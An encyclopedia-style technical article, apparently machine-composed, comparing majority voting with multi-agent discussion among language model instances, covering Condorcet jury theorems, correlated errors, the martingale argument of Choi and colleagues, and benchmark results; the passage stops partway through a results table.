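# Discussion versus independent voting among AI model instances

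## Voting, discussion and how they are compared

Independent voting and discussion are two ways of getting a single answer from several runs of an AI language model. In independent voting, each run answers the question without seeing the others' answers, and the most common answer wins. In discussion, the runs read one another's answers, usually with the reasoning behind them, and may revise their own before a final decision. Much of the literature calls discussion multi-agent debate, and some calls it deliberation. Both methods can make a model more accurate without retraining it. Researchers disagree about whether discussion adds anything beyond what a vote provides, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measure and what they compare it against.

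### Why one model gives several answers

A *model instance* is one separate run of a model. Instances of the same model share the same weights (the numbers set during training), but they can answer the same question differently because their text is generated partly at random. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. Each token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities, so a single unusual draw near the start can lead to a different solution.

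Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the software always choose the most probable token, reduces this variation but does not remove it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran five instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature zero on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models. The five instances disagreed on 1,048 of the questions.

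The simplest way to use this variation is to count the answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many solutions to the same question, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. They named the method self-consistency, which is now the usual name for voting in which all the answers come from one model. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he rode between the stops. When PaLM-540B, a large Google model, took the most probable token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second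 stop at mile 45.

Voting over several samples from one model assumes that sound lines of reasoning, however different, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, a vote over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its own solution did not improve on the plain count. Accuracy was 59.9% with the raw probability and 74.1% with the probability adjusted for the length of the solution. According to Wang and colleagues, five or ten samples bring most of the gain. The method requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters, and errors that are spread across different answers. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, the vote returns that mistake, and taking more samples makes this outcome more likely.

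### The standard discussion protocol

Discussion usually begins as a vote does, with several instances of one model answering the question independently. In the protocol from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), the software then gives each instance a new prompt containing the other instances' responses, including their reasoning, and asks for an updated answer. For mathematics, the prompt offered the other solutions "as additional information". All instances revise at the same time, so each reads what the others wrote in the previous round. This step repeats for a fixed number of rounds, by the end of which the instances have nearly always converged. If they have not, a majority vote over the last round decides, as Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) state the protocol in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. The instances receive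 no outside evidence during the discussion, only text written by other copies of the same model.

One of the published transcripts concerns the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance set up the wrong equation, tried some values and arrived at 225. The other found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After reading this, the first instance accepted the figure of 140 rubies but kept a mistake about the emeralds and changed its answer to 560. It agreed on 595 a round later.

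The wording of the prompt affects these discussions. Du and colleagues found that their instances tended to agree with one another readily, and that prompts that made them hold on to their own solutions for longer slowed convergence but improved the final answers.

Their main experiments ran three instances of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, for two rounds. The results on the two mathematical tests were as follows.

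| Procedure | Arithmetic | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One instance that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote among three instances | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Discussion among three instances | 81.8% | 85.0% |

These results made discussion popular. Each test had 100 questions, so discussion's lead over the vote on GSM8K amounts to four questions, and the reported margin of error on each figure is about the same size. The lead in arithmetic is much larger. On three further tests (biographies of computer scientists, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and legal moves in chess), discussion again beat a single instance, on MMLU by 71.1% to 63.9%. Du and colleagues left the vote out of these three tests because, they said, individual responses are hard to compare. That reason is fair for biographies but less convincing for MMLU, where they could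 have counted option letters. They also report that on some questions discussion reached the correct answer even though every instance was wrong at first, which no vote can do.

Later work found that some early gains from discussion arose because the scoring program sometimes failed to find an answer that was in the model's text. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on GSM8K. With the 2023 extraction rules, discussion beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told every instance to end with its answer in a fixed format, the vote beat discussion by 94.0% to 88.7%. Extraction failures can affect the two procedures unequally. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found unreadable answers most often in the first round, where they count against the vote, and therefore compared the two procedures only on questions where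 the program could read every answer.

### What discussion has to beat

Since the instances answer independently before they discuss anything, every discussion already contains a vote that somebody could have taken and stopped at. Choi and colleagues accordingly treat independent voting as discussion with zero rounds. Let A(t) be the share of questions on which a vote after t rounds picks the correct answer, and let p be the accuracy of a single instance. The gain that a paper reports when it compares T rounds of discussion with one instance then splits into two parts:

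A(T) − p = [A(0) − p] + [A(T) − A(0)]

The difference in score between a single instance and a group after discussion is the gain from voting plus the change caused by discussion. That change can be negative even when the total is positive. For five instances of Llama3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, Choi and colleagues report average scores over seven tests of 62.0% for one instance, 72.4% for the first-round vote and 69.3% after two rounds of discussion. The group's score after discussion was 7.3 points higher than the single instance's, because voting added 10.4 points and discussion then lost 3.1.

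The second bracket is not always negative. In ten mixed-model teams that Ferreira and colleagues tested, accuracy rose from 84.6% with one round, which is a plain vote, to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat through five. But two rounds also generate twice as many answers, and a plain vote over that many answers might have done as well.

An instance that revises its answer after discussion has both read its peers' answers and had a second try. To separate these effects, some experiments add a no-peer control, in which the instance reconsiders without seeing any other answers. In the GPT-4o experiment of Hao and colleagues, instances changed 37% of their answers to the disputed questions when a prompt merely asked them to reconsider. The first-round vote was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions. It was right on 77.4% after one round in which the instances read their peers' full reasoning, and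 on the same share after they reconsidered without peers. Reading peers' reasoning therefore gave no visible gain beyond that of a second try.

### Individual and group accuracy

A study can report individual accuracy, the share of participants' answers that are correct, or group accuracy, the share of questions on which the final vote is correct. Discussion can change one without changing the other. Suppose that five instances answer three questions, that the instances that get question 3 wrong all give the same wrong answer, and that during discussion every minority switches to the majority's answer.

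| Question | Correct before | Vote before | Correct after | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | right | 5 of 5 | right |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | right | 5 of 5 | right |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | wrong | 0 of 5 | wrong |
| Accuracy | 8 of 15 (53%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Discussion raises individual accuracy by 13 points, and a transcript would show four instances switching from a wrong answer to a right one, but the group decides exactly as it would have without discussion. This is expected whenever instances follow the majority and the majority is right more often than not, because average individual accuracy rises to the accuracy of the vote, which doesn't change.

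Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% after instances reconsidered their answers without peers and 45.9% after they read their peers' reasoning. Group accuracy was the same in both conditions, because the peers' reasoning changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

The vote can also improve while individual accuracy stays the same. If a group of five goes from five correct members to four on one question, and from two to three on another, its individual accuracy is unchanged, but the majority is now right on both questions instead of only the first. So we can't tell whether the vote changed just from individual accuracy staying flat over several rounds, as Choi and colleagues report for most of their tests.

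### Three procedures under one name

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate and found no widely accepted definition of the term. Most of the designs resemble the 2023 protocol, in which every instance receives every other instance's messages word for word and a vote ends the exchange. The survey attributes this to convention, since few researchers have compared the alternatives systematically.

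In a mixture-of-agents, one model call reads all the answers and writes the final one, without a vote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, call the models that supply the first answers proposers and the model that combines them the aggregator. The aggregator receives a prompt to write a single improved reply, with a warning that some of the responses may be biased or wrong. Designers can stack several such layers, but a single call still writes the final answer. That answer may contain things that no proposer wrote, and it scored better than when the same model only picked the best proposal. With six open models as proposers, the system won 65.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for GPT-4o alone. In that test, a GPT-4-based evaluator chooses which of two replies to an open-ended instruction it prefers, so the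 result reflects preferred writing more than correct answers.

Judged debate is older and has a different purpose. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither system has a reason to adopt the other's view. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes debate for oversight, which helps a judge assess answers that the judge may be unable to produce or check alone, from debate for answer generation, which is meant to improve the participants' joint output. Evidence about one does not easily apply to the other, because a debater that persuades its opponent of something false must still convince the judge, whereas an instance persuaded in a peer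 discussion has a vote on the answer.

### The positions

Researchers have reached four different conclusions about discussion among peers. Choi and colleagues argue from seven tests that voting is enough, because the first-round vote accounts for most of the gains that earlier papers credited to discussion. They also make a stronger, theoretical claim that discussion is neutral on average. In their model of how instances update, the expected probability of the correct answer is the same after a round as before it, which makes it a martingale. In contrast, a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues gives conditions under which discussion beats the first vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets this theorem beside the martingale result. Others hold that discussion does harm even where accuracy rises slightly, because it makes the instances fail together.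 Batra and colleagues found gains of at most about one point over the first vote, while unanimous wrong answers became 3.1 to 7.4 points more frequent than among instances that reconsidered alone.

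## The case for voting: jury theorems and their limits

The argument for simply counting votes dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered groups, such as juries, that choose between two options, one of which is correct. His jury theorem assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each picks the correct option with the same probability p, and p is above one half. It also assumes that they are independent, so learning that some voters are right does not change the probability that the others are. Under these assumptions, for odd-sized groups, which cannot tie, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

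### How a majority beats its members

For an odd number n of voters, the probability of a correct majority is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. If five voters are each right with probability 0.6, exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and all five with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.683. This probability rises to 0.753 with 11 voters and 0.979 with 101.

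To see where the gain comes from, add two voters to a group of n. They can change the outcome only if the group was split as evenly as an odd number allows. If the correct side was one vote behind, two correct votes rescue it, and if it was one vote ahead, two wrong votes defeat it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the net gain:

P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, (n − 1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2) · (2p − 1)

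Only the last factor can be negative, so adding two voters makes the majority more accurate when p is above one half and less accurate when p is below it. Five voters who are each right with probability 0.4, for example, produce a correct majority with probability only 0.317. The size of the gain also depends heavily on p. When p is 0.51, a majority of 101 voters is right with probability 0.580. An advantage this small produces a large gain only in a very large electorate, though a majority of 100,000 such voters would almost certainly be right.

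Voters need not be equally competent. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved in 1989 that the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows if average competence is above one half. In small groups, average competence does not reliably predict the majority's accuracy. If three voters are each right with probability 0.8 and two are always wrong, the average is 0.48, but the majority is right with probability 0.512.

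### More than two options

Language models often choose among four or ten options, or give a number, and may be right less than half the time. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. If voters vote independently and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely to win, even if they are right less than half the time. Its probability of winning approaches 1 as the group grows. The following values are from the paper's calculations, which count a tie as a failure.

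| Probability of each option, correct one first | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.664 | 0.937 | 0.987 | about 1 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.834 |
| 0.3, then three options at 0.2 and one at 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.653 | 0.812 | 0.980 |

The individual voters in the top two rows are about equally accurate, yet with 51 voters the chance of a correct result is 0.557 in one case and 0.937 in the other. The difference depends on the correct answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer, which is larger when errors are spread across different wrong answers. This is the theory behind self-consistency, which works best when faulty lines of reasoning reach different answers.

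Whether errors scatter or gather on one wrong answer depends on the model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared a model with itself, with and without a written chain of reasoning, on five benchmarks. Reasoning made the remaining errors gather on one wrong answer, which is bad for a vote. It also made errors rarer, which reduced by a factor of 2.7 the number of problems where the spread of answers decides the vote. Going from one sample to eight seemed to help the model three times as much without reasoning as with it.

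### Correlated votes

Critics of the theorem most often attack its assumption that voters are independent. They usually object that voters influence one another, but secret voting does not solve the problem, because common causes can correlate votes without any contact between voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and forbids them to talk to one another. Most of the panel will be wrong together if the published data wrongly suggest that banks are healthy, if they all rely on one mistaken theory, or if hot weather gives them all a headache. Instances of one model have many common causes, since they share their weights, and therefore everything they learned in training, as well as the wording of the question.

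Some correlation is tolerable. Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that Condorcet's limit survives if the average covariance between voters is small enough. A short calculation shows how much a given correlation costs. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that each score has variance p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between any two scores. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of voters then contributes a covariance of r · p(1 − p), and the variance of the share of correct votes is

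p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With independent votes the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r and never passes it. With r = 0.1, ten votes are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2, and a thousand are worth 9.9. Survey statisticians have long used the formula for people from the same household, whose answers resemble one another. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to repeated samples from one model. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached a similar conclusion about sources whose estimation errors are correlated. The losses can be large in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective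 Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes.

The effective number measures how precisely the votes estimate p, and it does not cap the accuracy of the majority. That accuracy depends on how often more than half the votes are correct, which can differ greatly between two groups with the same correlation. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a simple case. With probability r all voters copy a single common vote, and otherwise they vote independently, which makes the correlation between any two of them exactly r. The majority is then right with probability r · p + (1 − r) · P(n). For p = 0.6 and r = 0.25, this approaches 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.90 as the group grows. The effective number never exceeds four in this case, yet a majority vote of four independent voters, each right with probability 0.6, would be right only 64.8% of the time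 with ties settled by a coin toss.

Adding more voters cannot remove the remaining 10% of errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar minimum error rate from a different model of dependence, which it fits to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In that model, the correlation between errors also affects how large a majority a committee should require when false acceptances and false rejections are not equally harmful.

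### Independent only within a question

The software draws each answer from a single model separately, so once the question and prompt are fixed, one instance's answer carries no information about another's, provided that the calls share no hidden state. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) builds a theory of repeated calls on this assumption, and Bay and Yearick measured close to zero dependence between answers to the same problem. The instances' scores correlate across a test only because some questions are harder for the model than others. An error by one instance is a sign that the question is hard and that the others will err too.

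Assuming that votes are independent only within a question makes the independence condition easier to meet but the competence condition harder. The p in Condorcet's formula then has to be the model's accuracy on that question, and a model that is right on most questions may still be right less than half the time on a particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as a fundamental tension in the theory. The more circumstances we hold fixed to make votes independent, the more likely some of those circumstances are to mislead most voters.

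Suppose a test has two kinds of two-option questions. Each instance is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 40%. A single instance scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Applying Condorcet's formula to each kind separately gives the following:

| Votes | Accuracy on the easy 60% | Accuracy on the hard 40% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
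| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.126 | 0.630 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.078 | 0.624 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.610 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

Five votes score three points higher than one, but the gain disappears as the number of votes grows without limit. The first few votes add more correct answers on the easy questions than they lose on the hard ones. By 11 votes, accuracy on the easy questions has almost no room left to rise, while accuracy on the hard ones still has some way to fall. With unlimited votes, the group gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, which gives a score of 60%. A single instance also scores 60%, but that is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

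In this example the variance of the model's accuracy across questions is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.24 gives r = 0.25. Average accuracy and correlation are the same as in the copying example, where unlimited votes reached 0.90. A researcher can estimate both quantities by asking the model every question in a validation set twice, but at an accuracy of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.25, unlimited votes could still score anything from 0.24 to 0.96 by Liu's formulas. The score is lowest when the model's accuracy is just under one half on 72% of the questions, because a large vote then loses nearly all of them. For three votes the range narrows to 0.58 to 0.67. Three votes are certain to beat one only if pairs of answers to the same question with exactly one correct are more than twice as common as pairs with none correct. At an accuracy of 0.6, that requires a correlation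 below one sixth.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give a more extreme example. Each voter is right with probability 0.99 on half the problems and 0.49 on the other half. The average voter looks highly competent, being right 74% of the time, but a very large group is right only half the time. They propose a sufficient condition for larger groups to be reliably better: voters' accuracy is above one half by any given amount on at least as many problems as it is below one half by that amount. If this holds, the group's accuracy never falls as the group grows. It approaches the share of problems on which voters are right more than half the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time. The worked example fails this condition because the instances have an accuracy of 0.3 on 40% of questions and 0.7 on none.

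With more than two options, a question is hard for voting when the model's most likely answer is wrong, rather than when its accuracy is below one half. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the vote converges on the most likely answer, where each answer's probability is summed over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Real models show the same pattern. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, ran GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice versions of four datasets and found that accuracy on several tasks first rose and then fell as they added votes. This happened between 2 and 1,000 votes on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims, each with four possible verdicts. When they separated the claims by difficulty, accuracy rose throughout on the easy ones and fell on the hard ones. On one easy claim, the model gave the correct verdict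 67% of the time. On a hard one, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large vote was bound to choose the wrong verdict.

They explain the result with the same two-kinds model as in the worked example, and derive the best number of votes from it. With a share a of easy questions, an accuracy of p₁ on those and p₂ on the hard ones, and accuracy that rises before it falls, the best number is approximately

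2 · log[ a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the numbers above this is 5.96, which agrees with the near tie between five and seven votes in the table.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured how common hard questions are for small models on difficult science problems. On most of the problems, a vote over 64 samples had a lower expected accuracy than a single sample. The rate was similar on 151 problems set aside in advance. This rate doesn't reflect the size of each effect, however, and a few large gains could offset many small losses. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted questions into five groups by the model's accuracy on them and found that voting helped in the easy groups and was neutral or harmful in the hard ones. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this pattern, because sorting by accuracy groups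 together the questions below the threshold. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. A stronger model finds fewer questions hard on a given test, so a large vote does less harm there, but it will find more questions hard on a harder test.

One remedy is to vote only on the easy questions, but they are hard to identify without knowing the answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried two signals that take little compute: the level of agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about each token. A model can be as consistent when it is wrong as when it is right, and neither signal could prevent the losses.

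### What counting cannot repair

Voting can remove the part of a model's error that varies from one sample to the next, but it cannot help on a question where the model's most likely answer is wrong, even if many instances answer correctly. Bay and Yearick distinguish the chance that at least one sample is correct, which keeps rising with more samples, from the chance that the vote picks the correct answer, which they say levels off within a few dozen samples.

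The *recoverable headroom* is the share of questions on which at least one participant has the correct answer but the vote picks a wrong one. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) measured it in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*. For each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, they drew 128 samples from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups of eight, each with one vote. The majority was right on 40.7% of the questions, and at least one group was right on 44.7%, so the headroom was four percentage points.

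Part of it may be achievable without discussion. Sakai and colleagues let internally divided groups pass some of their weight to groups with similar reasoning, which raised accuracy to 42.2%. They counted tied majority votes as wrong, so some of that gain may come from breaking ties. Other weighting methods have done worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and none reliably beat the plain count.

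Discussion is a more radical attempt because it changes the answers before anyone counts them. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude from their theorem that deliberation is worthwhile when it turns hard problems into easy ones, because the share of problems that members find easy limits a large group's accuracy. In Condorcet's model, by contrast, discussion looks pointless or even dangerous, since large groups are already infallible and conversation threatens their independence. A small improvement in accuracy may not be enough to turn a hard problem into an easy one. If discussion raised each instance's accuracy on the hard questions in the worked example from 0.3 to 0.4, and the votes stayed independent within each question, five votes would be right on 32% of them instead of 16%, but a very large vote would still get all of them wrong.

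## The case that discussion is neutral: the martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues argue that when instances of one model discuss a question, the helpful and harmful changes of answer cancel out on average. They support this with a theorem about how likely an individual instance is to be right in an idealised discussion, and with experiments on real models that mostly compare group decisions.

### Beliefs as weights

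Take a question with K possible answers and number the correct one 1. In the theoretical model, each instance holds a positive weight α(k) for every answer k. Its belief in the correct answer is that answer's share of the total weight:

p = α(1) / [α(1) + α(2) + … + α(K)]

An instance answers in two steps. It first draws a set of K probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of choosing random probabilities that add up to 1. On average, each answer's probability equals its share of the total weight, and the probabilities vary less when the total weight is large. The instance then draws one answer according to these probabilities. The first step represents uncertainty about the question, and the second represents the randomness of text generation. Over both steps, the probability of a correct answer is p.

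In each round of discussion, an instance looks at the latest answers of the others and its own, counts how many chose each option, and adds the counts to its weights:

new α(k) = old α(k) + number of visible answers equal to k

This is how someone estimating unknown proportions from independent draws would apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. It also closely resembles a random process called the Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball from an urn of coloured balls, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The proportion of each colour changes a good deal at first, then settles at a level determined by chance in the early draws.

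### Why the expected belief stays the same

The proof takes a few lines. Let S be an instance's total weight and n the number of answers it sees. The weight on the correct answer is then pS. Assume that the instances whose answers it sees, itself included, have an average belief of p. The expected number of correct answers among the n is np, and the total weight after the round is always S + n. Therefore

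expected new belief = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

This makes the belief a martingale. Since the result holds in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, an instance's expected belief after any number of rounds equals its initial belief.

For example, let five instances each start with weight 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, and let all of them see all five answers. Each has a belief of 0.6, so on average three of the five answers are correct and two are wrong. The expected new weights are 6 and 4, and the belief is still 0.6. In any one discussion the count may differ from its average:

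| Correct answers among the five | Probability | New weights | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 3, 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 4, 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 5, 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 6, 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 7, 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 8, 2 | 0.8 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 0.6. An unlucky group does not tend to return to its starting belief. If only one of the five answers is correct, every belief falls to 0.4, and the expected belief after the next round is also 0.4.

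### What happens to the vote

Under the theorem, individual accuracy stays constant, but the accuracy of the group's vote can still change. In the example, a vote before any discussion is right with probability 0.683. Applying the majority formula to each row of the table and averaging gives 0.667 for a vote after one round and 0.662 after two. The vote gets worse because all five instances move to the same new belief, and a fall in belief lowers the majority's accuracy more than an equal rise raises it. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers it by 0.365, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 raises it by only 0.260. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* makes the general point that debate may change how strongly instances' answers correlate without raising their expected correctness.

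If the correct answer starts with less than half the weight, the effect is reversed. With starting weights of 2 for the correct answer and 3 for the wrong one, the first vote is right with probability 0.317 and a vote after one round of discussion with probability 0.333. Later papers sometimes overstate the theorem. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a proof that discussion cannot beat the majority vote in expectation. But the theorem is about individual beliefs, and neutral discussion can slightly improve the vote on a question that most instances get wrong.

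The Dirichlet model also leaves out the agreement that instances reach in most real discussions. In the model they keep sampling from their weights, so they go on disagreeing indefinitely. A simpler illustration, which does not come from Choi and colleagues, shows how much accuracy a group loses when neutral discussion ends in agreement. Five members each independently start with the correct answer with probability 0.6. At each step, one member chosen at random copies the answer of another chosen at random, and this continues until all five agree.

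When a step pairs a member who is right with one who is wrong, each is equally likely to copy the other, so the expected number of correct answers never changes. The discussion must end with either five correct answers or none, so a group that starts with k correct answers ends on the correct one with probability k/5. Averaged over all possible starts, the group ends up right with probability 0.6, compared with 0.683 for an immediate vote.

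The copying group gets some questions right that a vote would get wrong. It ends on the correct answer in 40% of the cases that start with two correct members and 20% of those that start with one. But it ends on a wrong answer in 40% of the cases that start with three correct members and 20% of those that start with four, and these cases are more common. Compared with the vote, it gains 0.108 in accuracy from the first group of cases and loses 0.190 from the second. If each member were right with probability 0.4, copying would beat the vote by 0.400 to 0.317. In both examples, copying gives the group the accuracy of a single member, which removes any gain or loss from voting.

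### Voting and discussion on seven tests

Experiments are needed to measure how much better a vote is than a discussion in practice, because neither theorem in the paper establishes this. Besides the martingale result, Choi and colleagues prove a version of the jury theorem that gives a minimum accuracy for the vote. When p is above one half, a vote of n instances is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²). For five instances with p = 0.6, this guarantees an accuracy of only 0.095, while the true value is 0.683.

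In the main experiments, five instances of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, both small models from 2024, answered between 100 and 300 questions on each of seven tests. Two tests were mathematical: arithmetic expressions and the GSM8K word problems. The other five were multiple-choice:

- the professional medicine questions from MMLU
- the formal logic questions from MMLU
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage
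- CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge
- HH-RLHF, which asks which of two texts people judged more helpful or less harmful.

The researchers tried three arrangements. In the first, every instance read all the others' responses. In the second, each instance read only some of them. In the third, a central instance combined the responses into an updated one. The average scores over the seven tests were as follows.

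| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All read all, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All read all, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads some, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Each reads some, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Central instance, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central instance, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

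The vote has the highest average for both models, but for Qwen this depends entirely on the two mathematical tests. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99.0%, while two rounds of discussion in which every instance read all the others' answers scored 76.0%. On the five multiple-choice tests, the same discussion averaged 70.3% against the vote's 69.1%, beating it on four and tying on HellaSwag. These leads are small, such as two questions out of 126 on formal logic. For Llama, the vote also had the higher average on the five multiple-choice tests, by 66.1% to 64.7%. HH-RLHF contributes little to the comparison because most of the procedures scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

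With larger models, the two methods scored nearly the same. On GSM8K, the vote of five instances of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3%, and the best discussion scored 94.0%. On HellaSwag, both scored 86.7%. Three instances of GPT-4 were given four of the tests, and on each one their score after one round of discussion was within one point of their vote's score. These models had little room to improve on some of the tests. For example, GPT-4's vote was right on 99.7% of the arithmetic questions.

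Instances of one model can also differ in their instructions. Choi and colleagues told some of the Qwen2.5-7B instances to answer as, for example, a mathematician, a lawyer or an economist. On GSM8K, the vote still scored higher, with 93.7% against 89.0% for the best discussion. On professional medicine, with a different set of roles, the best discussion scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

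The theorem suggests that discussion could be improved by making instances less likely to abandon correct answers, and Choi and colleagues tested three rules meant to do this on Qwen2.5-7B. Under one, an instance that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. Under another, each instance adopted the majority's answer with 30% probability and otherwise generated a new one. After five rounds in which every instance read all the others, these two rules averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, compared with about 71% for ordinary discussion. Both rules protect the result of the earlier vote from later changes, but they still scored below the 76.9% of a vote taken at the start.

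The third rule used the answer key. Once an instance gave the correct answer, the software locked that answer for the rest of the discussion. This raised the average to 82.9%. The rule can only be applied to questions whose answers are already known, and the gain may not come entirely from discussion. An instance that generated a fresh answer every round without seeing its peers' answers would also improve if the software locked its first correct one.

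### Is individual accuracy really flat?

As evidence for the martingale, Choi and colleagues plot the average accuracy of the five instances over successive rounds and describe the lines as "essentially flat". The appendix gives the plotted values, but they begin after the first exchange. A single instance's score, averaged over five independent runs, estimates the accuracy before that exchange. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B, with every instance reading all the others.

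| Test | Before discussion | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 46.1% | 45.6% |

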